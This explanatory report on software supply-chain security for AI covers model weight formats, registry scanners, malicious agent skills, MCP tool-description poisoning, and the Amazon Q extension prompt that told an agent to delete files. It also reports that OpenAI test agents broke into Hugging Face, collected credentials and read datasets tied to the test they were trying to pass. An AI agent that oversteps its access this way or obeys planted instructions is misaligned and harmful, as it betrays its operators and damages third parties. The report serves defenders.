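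Safetensors, a newer format, stores only data. A short header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and the numbers follow. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so loading a file only copies numbers into memory. GGUF, another common format for model weights, also restricts a file to a fixed structure. Pickle's main advantage over both is that it can store arbitrary Python objects.

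A restricted loader, a compromise for people who need a pickle file, permits only functions on an approved list. PyTorch has one, called the weights-only unpickler. A research project, *PickleBall* (2025), built another, which failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in its own tests. Thirty-six of those were from the YOLO family of object-detection models. Many YOLO models rely on `getattr`, a general Python function for looking up part of an object, which attackers can also use. An engineer whose model won't load may switch the restriction off.

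### How many models still use pickle

Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3 percent. The publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Older figures are much higher. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80 percent of open models used pickle in 2023, and a finding that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

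The drop from 80 to 9.3 percent probably overstates the change, because Qin's team counted only popular new repositories, and people still download old ones. The download figure may overstate the danger, since a repository can offer the same weights in both formats and its download count doesn't show which copy people loaded. Counting by file extension, as *PickleBall* did, also misclassifies some files. Of the 10,125 files that Qin's team suspected of needing pickle because of their extensions, 580 did not.

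### What a safe weights file leaves uncovered

Choosing a model with safetensors weights deals with step 4, but the rest of the download and the program that uses it can still pose a risk.

| Part | What it contains | When it can do harm | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle weights | Instructions for rebuilding the model | When the library reads the file | A restricted loader, or a safetensors copy |
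| Custom loading code | Python that defines the network or tokenizer | During loading, if the engineers allow it | Reading it, pinning it, and running it away from credentials |
| Tokenizer files | A vocabulary and rules for splitting text | At each request, by changing the text the model receives | Pinning the repository |
| Chat template | Rules for arranging a conversation as one text | At each request | Pinning, and a template engine that cannot run arbitrary code |
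| Serving software | The program that loads the model and answers requests | Whenever it runs | A lock file, prompt security fixes and few credentials |

A configuration file can describe a network made of standard layers, but researchers who invent a new layer have to supply custom loading code for it. In Transformers, users allow this code to run by setting `trust_remote_code=True`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom loading code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74 percent), 4.65 percent of ModelScope repositories and all 26 PyTorch Hub repositories.

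The study identified these repositories by a tag or by telltale filenames, so some of them may load without their custom code. But 1.74 percent is still a large number of programs, and they include well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1, the study's own example. New Hugging Face repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

A chat template, which adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's, is usually a small program too. It's often written in Jinja, a language with loops and conditions. If the template engine has a flaw, a hostile template may be able to run code on the server. Even without a flaw, the template determines what text the model receives, so anyone who can edit it can add an instruction to every conversation.

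The serving software has its own dependencies, so the malicious-package risks described earlier apply to it too. It also has to read files that strangers wrote, and a data-only format doesn't protect against bugs in the program that reads them.

### What the registry's scanners catch

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows users the results. According to Siddiq and colleagues, these tools mostly examine saved model files and do little to check the Python code beside them. They ran four such tools (ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit) on the repositories they had collected, and none reported anything in the code that could run during loading.

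Bandit, a general code checker, flagged 7.7 percent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. But 78 percent of its findings were `assert` statements, which are more a matter of style than security, so the 7.7 percent figure is a very poor measure of how much of the code is malicious.

An attacker can also keep the malware outside the repository. In May 2026, a fake OpenAI repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports that its `loader.py` file fetched malware from an outside server when it ran, so a scan of the repository's contents would miss the malware. Hugging Face removed the repository after the security company HiddenLayer reported it. CipherWatch puts the number of affected users at 244,000, though that is probably a count of downloads.

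Qin and colleagues looked at the scan results that Hugging Face displayed for pickle files. Of 8,859 files with a valid result, 5,840 were labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless. Another 685 pickle files with no valid result were also harmless. The researchers did not inspect the "safe" files by hand, so the survey can't show how many malicious files the scanners missed.

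To measure misses, they built a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files and ran three existing scanners on it, along with their own, DITTO:

| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | Harmless files it flagged | Malicious files it missed, among those scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

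PickleScan's zero miss rate in the last column excludes files that received no verdict. Seven of the malicious files were excluded this way because they had unusual packaging that PyTorch and similar frameworks can open but the three existing scanners could not. Someone who treats a missing result as a clean one would have loaded all seven.

The false alarms come mostly from judging a file by the names of the functions it imports. All three older scanners flagged the harmless YOLO models for using `getattr`. Fickling permits only a handful of built-in functions by default, so it flags almost every real model. Scanners that judge by name can also miss malicious files. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by number, and a malicious file can first change which function the number stands for. ModelScan scanned two such files and flagged neither.

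DITTO follows the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then gives a language model a record of what they would have done. The language model judges whether that behaviour is consistent with loading a model. This takes about four seconds per file. The results deserve some caution because the same researchers designed the scanner and assembled the test, including the two renumbering attacks. They also depend heavily on which language model is used. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though the researchers say these were demonstrations that did no real damage. A hostile file could also contain text meant to sway the language model. The researchers tried one such file, and DITTO still caught it.

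Engineers don't need a pickle scanner for a model that is available in safetensors and needs no custom code. If the model exists only as a pickle file, they can convert it to safetensors once, on an isolated machine with no credentials, and deploy the converted copy.

### Abandoned account names

A safe file format doesn't help the engineers if the name in their code leads to somebody else's model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, showed how this can happen. When a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name and upload a model under the old path. The flaw that Bloom Security later found in npm's trusted publishing had the same cause.

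If the publisher deletes its account, programs that request the model fail, and someone may investigate. The deletion is harder to notice if the publisher first transferred the model to another account, perhaps after a merger, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same request returns the stranger's model.

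Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services. In Google's Vertex AI catalogue, they found models whose author accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. They registered one of the account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. Deploying it through Vertex AI gave them access to its container. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the deployed model's permissions. They removed the harmful code afterwards. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by reusable names.

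They reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day and blocks the deployment of models whose authors' accounts no longer exist. Saraf and Balassiano warned in September 2025 that anyone who fetches models by name alone was still at risk.

Pinning the model to a commit closes this gap for a team's own downloads. The `revision` setting in Transformers accepts a commit hash, so if a stranger takes over the account, the request fails instead of returning the wrong files. The setting also accepts branches and tags, but these can move, so engineers need to give the hash. A model's configuration can also point to loading code in a second repository, and that code needs its own pin.

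Pinning a model version has no effect when a cloud catalogue chooses the version itself. Anyone who deploys from such a catalogue depends on the provider to check that the model's author hasn't changed.

### Signed models

An engineer may pin a model that is a convincing fake. A signature can guard against this by linking the files to a publisher. Because a model may consist of many files, the sensible method is to hash each one, list the hashes in a manifest, and sign the manifest. Anyone with the manifest can then detect a change to the weights, the template or the loading code. The Open Source Security Foundation has a specification for signing models this way, which publishers can use with Sigstore.

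It is unclear how many publishers sign their models, but checking signatures doesn't seem to be a routine part of loading one. Siddiq and colleagues compared the safeguards of five model registries in four categories: the registry's trust model, automated scanning, warnings to users, and isolation of running code. Signature checking was not one of the categories. Saraf and Balassiano advise teams to pin versions, keep their own copies and search their code for reusable names, but don't mention signatures.

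Signing would also help only if the loading program knew whose signature to expect. An attacker who had re-registered an abandoned account could sign the replacement model with a valid identity. The engineers would need a model policy similar to the one for their gateway.

### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

Pinning and scanning rely on the registry to deliver the correct files. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had entered part of its production infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that AI agents it was testing had carried out the attack.

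Hugging Face hosts datasets as well as models, and its servers automatically open uploaded datasets to process them. According to Hugging Face, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of these servers in two ways, through a loader that accepted remote code and through a template in a configuration file. The intruder then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

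OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the same account of the template but describes the other weakness as a flaw in how Hugging Face handled files in HDF5, a format for scientific data. It dates the first access to Hugging Face's servers to 11 July. By 12 July the agents had administrator-level access in several clusters and credentials for databases, code repositories and cloud services. The day before the intrusion, they had also found 14 Hugging Face credentials with write access, from several users' accounts, exposed on the public internet.

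The registry had the same problem as its users, because its servers held useful credentials and ran code in strangers' files when opening them.

Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications) it hosts. It also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. Its later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), narrows the customer content the agents accessed to five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the test the agents were trying to pass. The only customer records the agents read concerned search queries on the dataset server.

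OpenAI's account doesn't mention altered models either, but the two companies investigated together, so it isn't an independent check. The findings also depend on which logs and machines the investigators examined. The blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that finding no unauthorised release doesn't show that the intruder was unable to make one. The agents could presumably have used the exposed write credentials to change whatever those credentials allowed, even without entering Hugging Face's own systems.

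A team that had recorded the hashes of its model files before 10 July could check whether those files had changed by downloading them again and comparing hashes. Pinning a commit alone is a weaker safeguard, because the team would rely on the registry to return the right files for that commit.

Hugging Face closed the dataset code paths, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It tightened controls on what its clusters will run and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Its notice doesn't mention any change to how it stores or signs models.

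### Dependence on one registry

A successful attack on Hugging Face's hosted files would reach people who never visit the site. Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer*. Saraf and Balassiano found its models in the catalogues of Google, Microsoft and the data-science site Kaggle, so a malicious model could reach customers through a catalogue they trust for other reasons.

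Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open, The Next Web reported that month. Nvidia publishes its own models there, so it would run the service that hosts, scans and ranks its competitors' models. The purchase could fund better security, but it could also make the registry's rules depend on Nvidia's commercial interests. It is too early to judge either possibility.

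A team can reduce its dependence on a registry no matter who owns it. Saraf and Balassiano recommend checking important models and then copying them to storage the team controls. The engineers' sorting model is small, so a copy would take up little storage, and the assistant could then start without contacting Hugging Face.

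## MCP servers, skills and editor extensions

The engineers' coding agent reads text from its add-ons and may follow it, so they can't treat the add-ons as data the way they can treat their sorting model once they have copied it to their own storage. Besides the MCP server and the skill, the team uses an editor extension that puts the agent inside the code editor. Every repository they open can also bring its own settings.

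### How each add-on reaches the agent

When a session starts, the agent's host program requests a list of tools from each MCP server. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and the host adds these to the model's context, the text the model works from. A local server runs on the engineer's machine and can open any file she can. A remote server runs on its operator's machine and receives whatever the agent sends it.

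A skill's instructions enter the context when the agent uses the skill. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), these instructions may direct the agent to read other documents, run scripts from the folder or call other tools. An attacker can therefore put malicious content in the scripts or in the instructions.

An editor extension adds features to a code editor and runs with the permissions of the engineer who installed it. VS Code installs new versions automatically unless she turns this off, so anyone who can publish an update can run code on her machine without any action on her part.

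A repository can also contain settings for the programs that open it. Claude Code's settings can define hooks, so a repository can specify a command that runs whenever a session starts. VS Code has a similar file for tasks. An engineer who downloads a project gets these files along with the code.

| Add-on | What the model reads | What runs as code | How it can change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
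| Local MCP server | Tool descriptions and results | The server, with the engineer's rights | An unpinned package updates |
| Remote MCP server | Tool descriptions and results | Nothing on the engineer's machine | Its operator changes it at any time |
| Skill | SKILL.md and the documents it points to | Scripts, when the agent runs them | An update arrives, or someone edits the local copy |
| Editor extension | Any prompts built into it | The extension itself | It updates itself |
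| Repository settings | Instruction files for the agent | Hooks and tasks | An engineer pulls a colleague's changes |

### Plain language as the payload

In tool-description poisoning, an attacker hides instructions for the model in a tool's description. Suppose an issue-tracker server offers a search tool, and its operator adds a sentence asking the agent to include the contents of a key file in every search. The engineers see only a search tool, but the model reads the whole description. If the agent complies, it sends the key off the machine in an ordinary search request.

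Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, point out that a poisoned tool description can work even if the agent never calls that tool. The model reads every description while deciding what to do and cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

A scanner that looks for suspicious code may find nothing in such a description, and skills have the same problem. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* cites a study that confirmed malicious skills by their behaviour and found 84.2 percent of the malicious behaviour in SKILL.md rather than in code.

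A malicious instruction works only if the model follows it, while malware in a package usually does what its author programmed. In a pilot test for the same study, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote free text such as a destination city, and attacks hidden there failed in all nine trials. It passed along URLs and dates unchanged, and attacks hidden in those succeeded. The larger GPT-4o refused values that were recognisably code. Testing a skill with one model on one task therefore reveals little about how it behaves with another.

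Reviewers may not look for the wording that sways a model's choice of skill. In *Agent Skill Security*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) gave a model five skills to choose from for each request, one of them malicious. Adding a false endorsement such as "Official Skill" led the model to choose the malicious skill for 45.6 percent of requests, while instructions aimed directly at the model succeeded for only 4.7 percent. The paper names two different Gemini models for this test, so it is unclear which one produced these figures.

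### Threats that skills share with packages, and new ones

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats*, published in November 2026, covers all 48,682 skills that ClawHub listed in March. Code was present in 44.3 percent of them, and the rest contained only text. The researchers looked for unintentional flaws and assumed an attacker who controls only material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

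One study of agent skills separated threats that skills inherit from packages (outdated dependencies and mistakes in the skill's own code) from those that exist only because an agent runs the skill (risky install commands in the instructions and credentials in the output). After an automated scan, the researchers reviewed the results by hand and attacked 40 cases in a sandbox.

| Threat | Also found in packages? | Skills the scan flagged | Skills with a real problem | Successful sandbox attacks |
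|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency with a publicly known flaw | Yes | 1,555 | 47 | 0 of 14 |
| Mistake in the skill's own code | Yes | 848 | 315 | 21 of 22 |
| Risky install command in SKILL.md | No | 3,440 | About 910 (estimate) | Not tested |
| Credential printed in the output | No | 433 | 22 | 3 of 4 |

Outdated dependencies were common but rarely dangerous. Among skills whose exact dependency versions the researchers could determine, 49.6 percent used at least one version with a known flaw, but the agent's input could reach the flawed function in only 47 skills. Of the skills with flawed dependencies, 78.3 percent had at least one flaw that was already public when the skill was published. Most of the exact Python pins with known flaws came from `pip freeze` lists uploaded by five skill authors. Six months later, skill authors had fixed only 1.7 percent of the problems.

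Mistakes in a skill's own code were much easier to exploit. One skill sent excerpts from an e-book to a language model, asked it to write a Python function for finding chapters, and ran the result. An attacker who hid an instruction in the book could get malicious code into that function, which would then run with access to the user's keys.

Some of the risky install commands download a script from the web and run it immediately. Packages normally put such commands in the installer, but only about 40 skills did, while roughly 910 put them in SKILL.md, where they run only if the model issues them. Printed credentials are a problem because the host returns a skill's output to the model, so an attacker can use a later prompt injection in the same conversation to request them. The count of 22 is probably low, since a sample of the less obvious cases suggests about 125 more.

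The researchers also gave a live agent using GPT-4o-mini 200 of the skills flagged for code mistakes, together with content containing planted instructions. The agent executed the attacker's command with 97 of them. In 95 of those cases, it had copied the attacker's text into its own command line, and the shell, the program that interprets commands, ran part of that text before the skill started. The skill's quality therefore hardly mattered, and 56 of the 97 had no confirmed mistake.

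When the researchers repeated the 97 attacks with a tool that starts programs directly, without a shell, 10 succeeded, compared with 92 with the shell. Agent makers can adopt this change without altering any skills. Success rates may be lower for the stronger models developers now use, but the weakness lies in how the host runs commands, so a better model doesn't remove it.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

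Early in 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub in a campaign that researchers call ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers gave the skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. The skills installed programs that stole model keys, SSH keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. The security company Antiy attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

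*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 of them (86.3 percent) offered a harmless-looking task but told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. These skills relied on conventional malware to do the damage and used their text to get it installed. A few of the 703 skills rewrote the agent's description of its identity and goals. Most of the sample comes from a few large campaigns, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers try subtler methods.

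Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) collects several, including two from Koi Security, the company that disclosed ClawHavoc.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, start of February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi Security, mid-February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | At most 7.7% |
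| A February scan of several registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven registries | 400 | 0.27% |

Koi Security counted malicious skills in one marketplace during an attack, while the two larger studies counted them across several registries. The 400 in *MalSkills* are a minimum, because the researchers reviewed only the 620 skills their tool had flagged. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed just 76 malicious skills, mostly from an older copy of ClawHub, but its researchers say they had no time to review everything their scanner flagged. The share of skills found to be malicious seems to depend far more on when and where researchers looked than on any stable rate.

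Shen and colleagues cite a scan of 3,984 ClawHub skills that found a security issue in 36.82 percent of them and "1,467 malicious payloads". The payload count is probably a mistake. 1,467 is 36.82 percent of 3,984, so it probably counts every skill with an issue, including those with honest mistakes.

### A census of MCP servers

Kraishan (2026, *Same Name, Different Server*) collected all 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353 of them for eight kinds of weakness by matching text patterns. Kraishan then checked samples of the results by hand and reduced the rate for each weakness by its share of false alarms.

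The most common serious weakness was accepting network connections without checking who is calling. The scanner flagged it in 9.6 percent of servers, or 6.8 percent after correction for false alarms. The rate for command injection, where outside input can end up in a command, fell from 1.06 to 0.18 percent because most of those alarms were false. After correction, about 7.6 percent of servers had at least one serious weakness. *Exposed by Design* (2026) instead tested live servers on the public internet. Of the 414 it examined, 91.8 percent lacked OAuth, the standard way to grant an outside program limited access to an account, though some may have checked callers in other ways.

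Kraishan's scanner found no poisoned tool descriptions, and Kraishan puts the upper limit at 0.027 percent of servers. That limit looks too low because it assumes the scanner could check the descriptions of all 14,353 servers, but it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it fetched. Using 4,238 as the base raises the limit to about 0.09 percent. The scanner can also miss disguised wording, and Kraishan had no examples to check by hand, so could not measure how well it detects poisoning.

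*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites an earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5 percent of them, or about 100. The two studies used different servers and detectors, so their results don't establish how common poisoning is, but Kraishan's result makes it unlikely that blatant cases are widespread in the official registry.

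A server's popularity is a weak guide to its safety. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of serious findings, at 7.5 percent, but the second-least popular tenth had the highest, at 18.6 percent, and there was no steady trend in between.

### Changes after approval

In a rug pull attack, a server or skill behaves well until people approve it, then becomes malicious. Kraishan measured how often this could happen unnoticed. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1 percent had changed their description, packages or network address. In 40.6 percent, the names stayed the same while the description or destination changed, and 370 servers (4.2 percent) had moved to a different host under the same registry name.

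Kraishan doesn't claim that these 370 moves were malicious, and most were probably routine. But an installed client gets no notice of a move, so it can't distinguish a new hosting contract from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, the text that matters most to the model, so anyone who relies on its version history would miss changes to them.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers in the same registry for 89 days and found that 25 percent changed their listing. This is close to Kraishan's result when measured against the whole registry, where 21 percent of servers had changed. Kraishan's own percentage looks different because it leaves out servers with a single version.

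Bharti also found that only 3.3 percent of servers changed their registry description, which is at most 100 characters long, within 30 days. The model reads a separate set of tool descriptions, and no study discussed here has measured how often those change.

### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an outsider added a prompt to the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The prompt instructed the agent to wipe the user's files and delete their cloud resources. The Hacker News reports that the person proposed the change in the extension's public repository and that the project accepted it. Amazon then published it to the extension marketplace in version 1.84.0.

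Amazon removed the version and released 1.85.0. It described the event as an attempted modification that affected no production services or end users. "Attempted" understates what happened, because the change reached the marketplace. The Hacker News calls the prompt "defective", which is consistent with nobody having lost data. Amazon also replaced credentials, which suggests that the outsider had more access than an ordinary proposal would give, although neither Amazon nor The Hacker News explains how. The outsider told The Hacker News that they wanted to expose the company's "illusion of security and lies".

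The prompt could work without malware because the assistant already had tools for deleting files and running commands. A malware scanner could easily have missed it, but a colleague reading the change would have understood it. The natural safeguard would have been to require a second person to approve both the change and the release. Users could have protected themselves by turning off automatic updates and waiting a few days before installing each version.

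### Settings files that restart malware

The worm that spread from TanStack's packages in May 2026 persisted through coding agents' settings files, as the Tensorlake malware did in October.

Cleanup therefore has to include the settings file, which stays in place after the bad package is removed. Git may already have copied the file to colleagues who never installed the package. Switching off install scripts or using a cooldown doesn't protect them, because the file comes from the team's own repository.

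VS Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before it runs the folder's tasks. The answer also applies to files that arrive later, so an engineer who trusted a project last month isn't asked again after pulling a colleague's infected change. The four engineers should therefore review changes to these files as carefully as code changes, and require a second person's approval before they reach the main branch. After an infection, they should check every branch, since a worm with a stolen token may have written to all of them.

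### Signatures and admission checks

A publisher can sign a skill's manifest, a file that lists the skill's contents and the permissions it requests. A registry can then reject skills that are unsigned or were altered after signing. Badhe and Tiwari tested this defense on 327 harmless skills and six kinds of attack. Three attacks broke a structural rule, for example by omitting the signature or replacing a fixed version with an older one. The other three kept the structure valid but requested needless permissions, misdescribed the skill or hid instructions in it.

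| Check before publication | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills refused |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, hashes and fixed rules | 52.9% | 0% |
| Review by a language model | 42.9% | 20% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20% |

The fixed rules let in about half of the malicious skills, which would be expected if they stopped the structural attacks and missed most of the others. A signature shows who published a skill, but the publisher may be the attacker. Adding a language model's review helped a great deal, but on a registry the size of ClawHub, a 20 percent refusal rate would mean rejecting more than 9,000 harmless skills. None of these figures include the people a registry would probably need to handle appeals.

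### Tying the audit to the copy the agent loads

An audit protects users only if the agent loads the same files that the auditors examined. Shen and colleagues built SIGIL to guarantee this. Several auditors review and vote on each skill, and the registry stores the approved version with its hash in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. When the agent requests the skill, a loader recomputes the hash and rejects the skill if the result doesn't match the stored hash.

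The researchers made 250 altered copies of 50 harmless skills, and the loader blocked all of them. This mainly confirms that the program works, since any change to a file changes its hash. They also submitted the altered copies as new versions, as an attacker with a publisher's account would, and the auditors rejected 95.1 percent. The rest would have received a valid record of approval. Looking up and checking a skill took an average of 52 to 158 milliseconds, depending on the kind of database.

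SIGIL protects an agent only if the agent's provider makes SIGIL's loader the sole way to load a skill. Hashing also doesn't stop skills that are harmless alone but harmful together, as when one skill leads the agent to misuse another's permission. The loader therefore automatically grants only the permissions that all the loaded skills share. Shen and colleagues report that this stopped 90.2 percent of 33 such attacks, but they also mention a single missed case, which would make the rate 97 percent. They don't claim to stop skills from influencing one another through the text of the conversation.

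### Pinning add-ons and choosing where they come from

Pinning gives a team much of the same protection without a new registry. The engineers can pin a local MCP server's package by hash and keep their own copy of the skill in their repository, where any change appears in review. Bhardwaj describes MCPShield, a tool that records hashes of MCP server configurations in a lock file and detects changes to them. Pinning preserves whatever was there at the time, so someone has to read the text first.

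A team can't pin a remote server, because the operator controls what runs. Kraishan recommends that the client record the server's address when the user first approves it and ask for approval again if the address changes. The client could do the same with the tool descriptions, although a server could still change its behaviour without changing its descriptions.

Asking for approval again when a description changes need not be a burden. Bharti counted about two description changes a day per thousand listed servers, so a team with ten servers would get about seven requests a year. The number could be higher, since tool descriptions may change more often than the registry descriptions Bharti counted. Bharti also tried making fewer checks by rechecking only the 5 percent of servers that had changed most in the past. This caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed,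 and it couldn't cover new servers. Comparing hashes catches every change in the text.

Curated registries have had mixed results in keeping out bad add-ons. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, three registries that advertise security checks. Anthropic moderates its own skill repository, but Bhardwaj notes that no formal model limits what its skills can do once they run. A company can instead keep an internal list of the few add-ons its engineers need. Four engineers with one server and one skill can read all the descriptions and instructions, which the operators of a registry with 48,682 skills cannot do by hand.

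## What coding agents are permitted to do

Engineers can read every skill and tool description they install, but they can't check bug reports that haven't been written yet. If an agent follows an instruction hidden in a bug report, the damage depends on what the agent is able to do.

### Where an agent's authority comes from

A coding agent on a laptop normally runs as an ordinary program under the engineer's account. It can open any file she can open, run any command she can run and use her network connection. If she has logged in to GitHub's command-line tool, the agent can use the same login to push code or change settings wherever she can. The agent has these rights as soon as she starts it, without anyone having to grant them.

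Teams usually give coding agents additional credentials. Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway* (2026) describes teams copying model keys and MCP credentials into each agent's configuration on every laptop and runner. Anyone who obtains one of those configuration files also obtains the credentials in it.

Credentials can also leak through an agent's normal work. According to Help Net Security, LiteLLM has seen Claude Code include a user's GitHub token in a response, so a gateway that logs responses may store the token. LiteLLM later dropped its theory that the October attack began this way, but its observation of the leak doesn't depend on that theory. In March, LiteLLM also fixed a flaw in which a custom guardrail, a filter that checks requests, could write users' keys into its logs in plain text.

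Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the access its task requires, and only while the task lasts. An inherited login violates both conditions, because an agent correcting a spelling mistake has the same rights as one preparing a release and keeps them after the task ends.

Excess authority is especially risky in a program that takes requests from other people. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, where it recorded usage statistics. A user who had no right to change the company's billing file, which was in that directory, named it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler used its own permission to write the output and overwrote the billing records.

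A coding agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because its instructions and the material it works on both reach the model as text. When the agent acts on a sentence planted by a customer, GitHub receives only the engineer's valid token. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes more generally that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions are authorised. It advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent is acting.

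### A bug report with an instruction in it

Suppose one of the engineers asks the agent to fix a bug a customer reported. The agent reads the report, which a stranger wrote. It holds a token for the company's private repository and can use the network to look up documentation. If the report contains an instruction to send a configuration file to a web address, and the model complies, the customer receives the file.

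The theft needs all three conditions, so the engineers can prevent it by removing any one of them.

| What the engineers remove | How they do it | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's text | An engineer reads the report and writes the task in her own words | Nothing through the report, though the agent may meet other strangers' text in packages or documentation |
| The token and other secrets | The agent works on a copy of the code, in a container without credentials, and an engineer pushes the result | Leak the copied code, or put a harmful change in the fix |
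| The network | The agent's commands cannot connect to anything outside the machine | Delete files, or put a harmful change in the fix |

Removing network access takes more care than the table shows. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, so the host program has to keep its connection to the provider open while blocking network access for the commands the agent runs. The agent may also have tools that publish text. If it can reply to the customer in the issue tracker, it can put the secret in its reply without any other network access. The engineers have to close every route by which the agent could send text to a place outsiders can read.

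Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) gives the best-known form of the rule against combining three conditions in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Meta intended the rule to hold until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

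The third condition in Willison's test covers only external communication, while Meta's also covers changes of state, such as deleting files. The difference matters for coding agents because they can do damage without communicating with anyone. For example, the prompt that an outsider slipped into Amazon's Q extension told the agent to delete files. An agent without a network connection would pass Willison's test but could still delete them.

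Neither rule makes the remaining combinations harmless. An agent that reads strangers' text and can change a public repository, but holds no secrets, could still add malicious code that the project's users then install. A diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore goes too far in labelling every pair of properties "safe". Meta itself aimed only to avoid the most severe consequences of prompt injection.

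### When the agent needs all three

Many useful tasks seem to need all three conditions. In *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, Bowley argues that people underestimate how much the rule restricts agents. He counts source code as private data and open-source code as untrusted input. By this definition, an agent working on a company's product meets two conditions even before it reads a bug report, and it meets the third as soon as it can search the web.

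This objection is fair as a description of how people work today, but Meta's rule applies to a single session, so a team can divide the work among sessions. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* explains that if one session needs all three properties, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

The engineers could split the bug fix into two sessions. In the first, the agent reads the customer's report in a container that holds a copy of the code and no secrets, and writes a test that reproduces the bug. An engineer reads the test. In the second, an agent that has never seen the report gets the test and the repository. Because a stranger's report influenced the test, the test also has to run without access to the credentials. This takes an engineer a few minutes per bug, and it fails if she doesn't read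 the test carefully.

For this task, removing the secrets is probably easier than dividing the work. Fixing a bug requires the code but rarely a live token. The objection is stronger for an assistant that answers email, because the private data and the untrusted text are in the same inbox.

### The Nx compromise

Attackers who can already run code on a developer's machine can prompt an agent there directly, without going through a bug report. In August 2025, malware in Nx, a popular tool for building and testing software, started the AI assistants it found on victims' computers and prompted them to look for secrets.

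The first malicious Nx release appeared on npm on 26 August. According to Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, which summarises the maintainers' advisory, the attacker exploited a flaw in one of Nx's GitHub workflows to obtain an npm publishing token, then uploaded the releases directly without changing Nx's source code.

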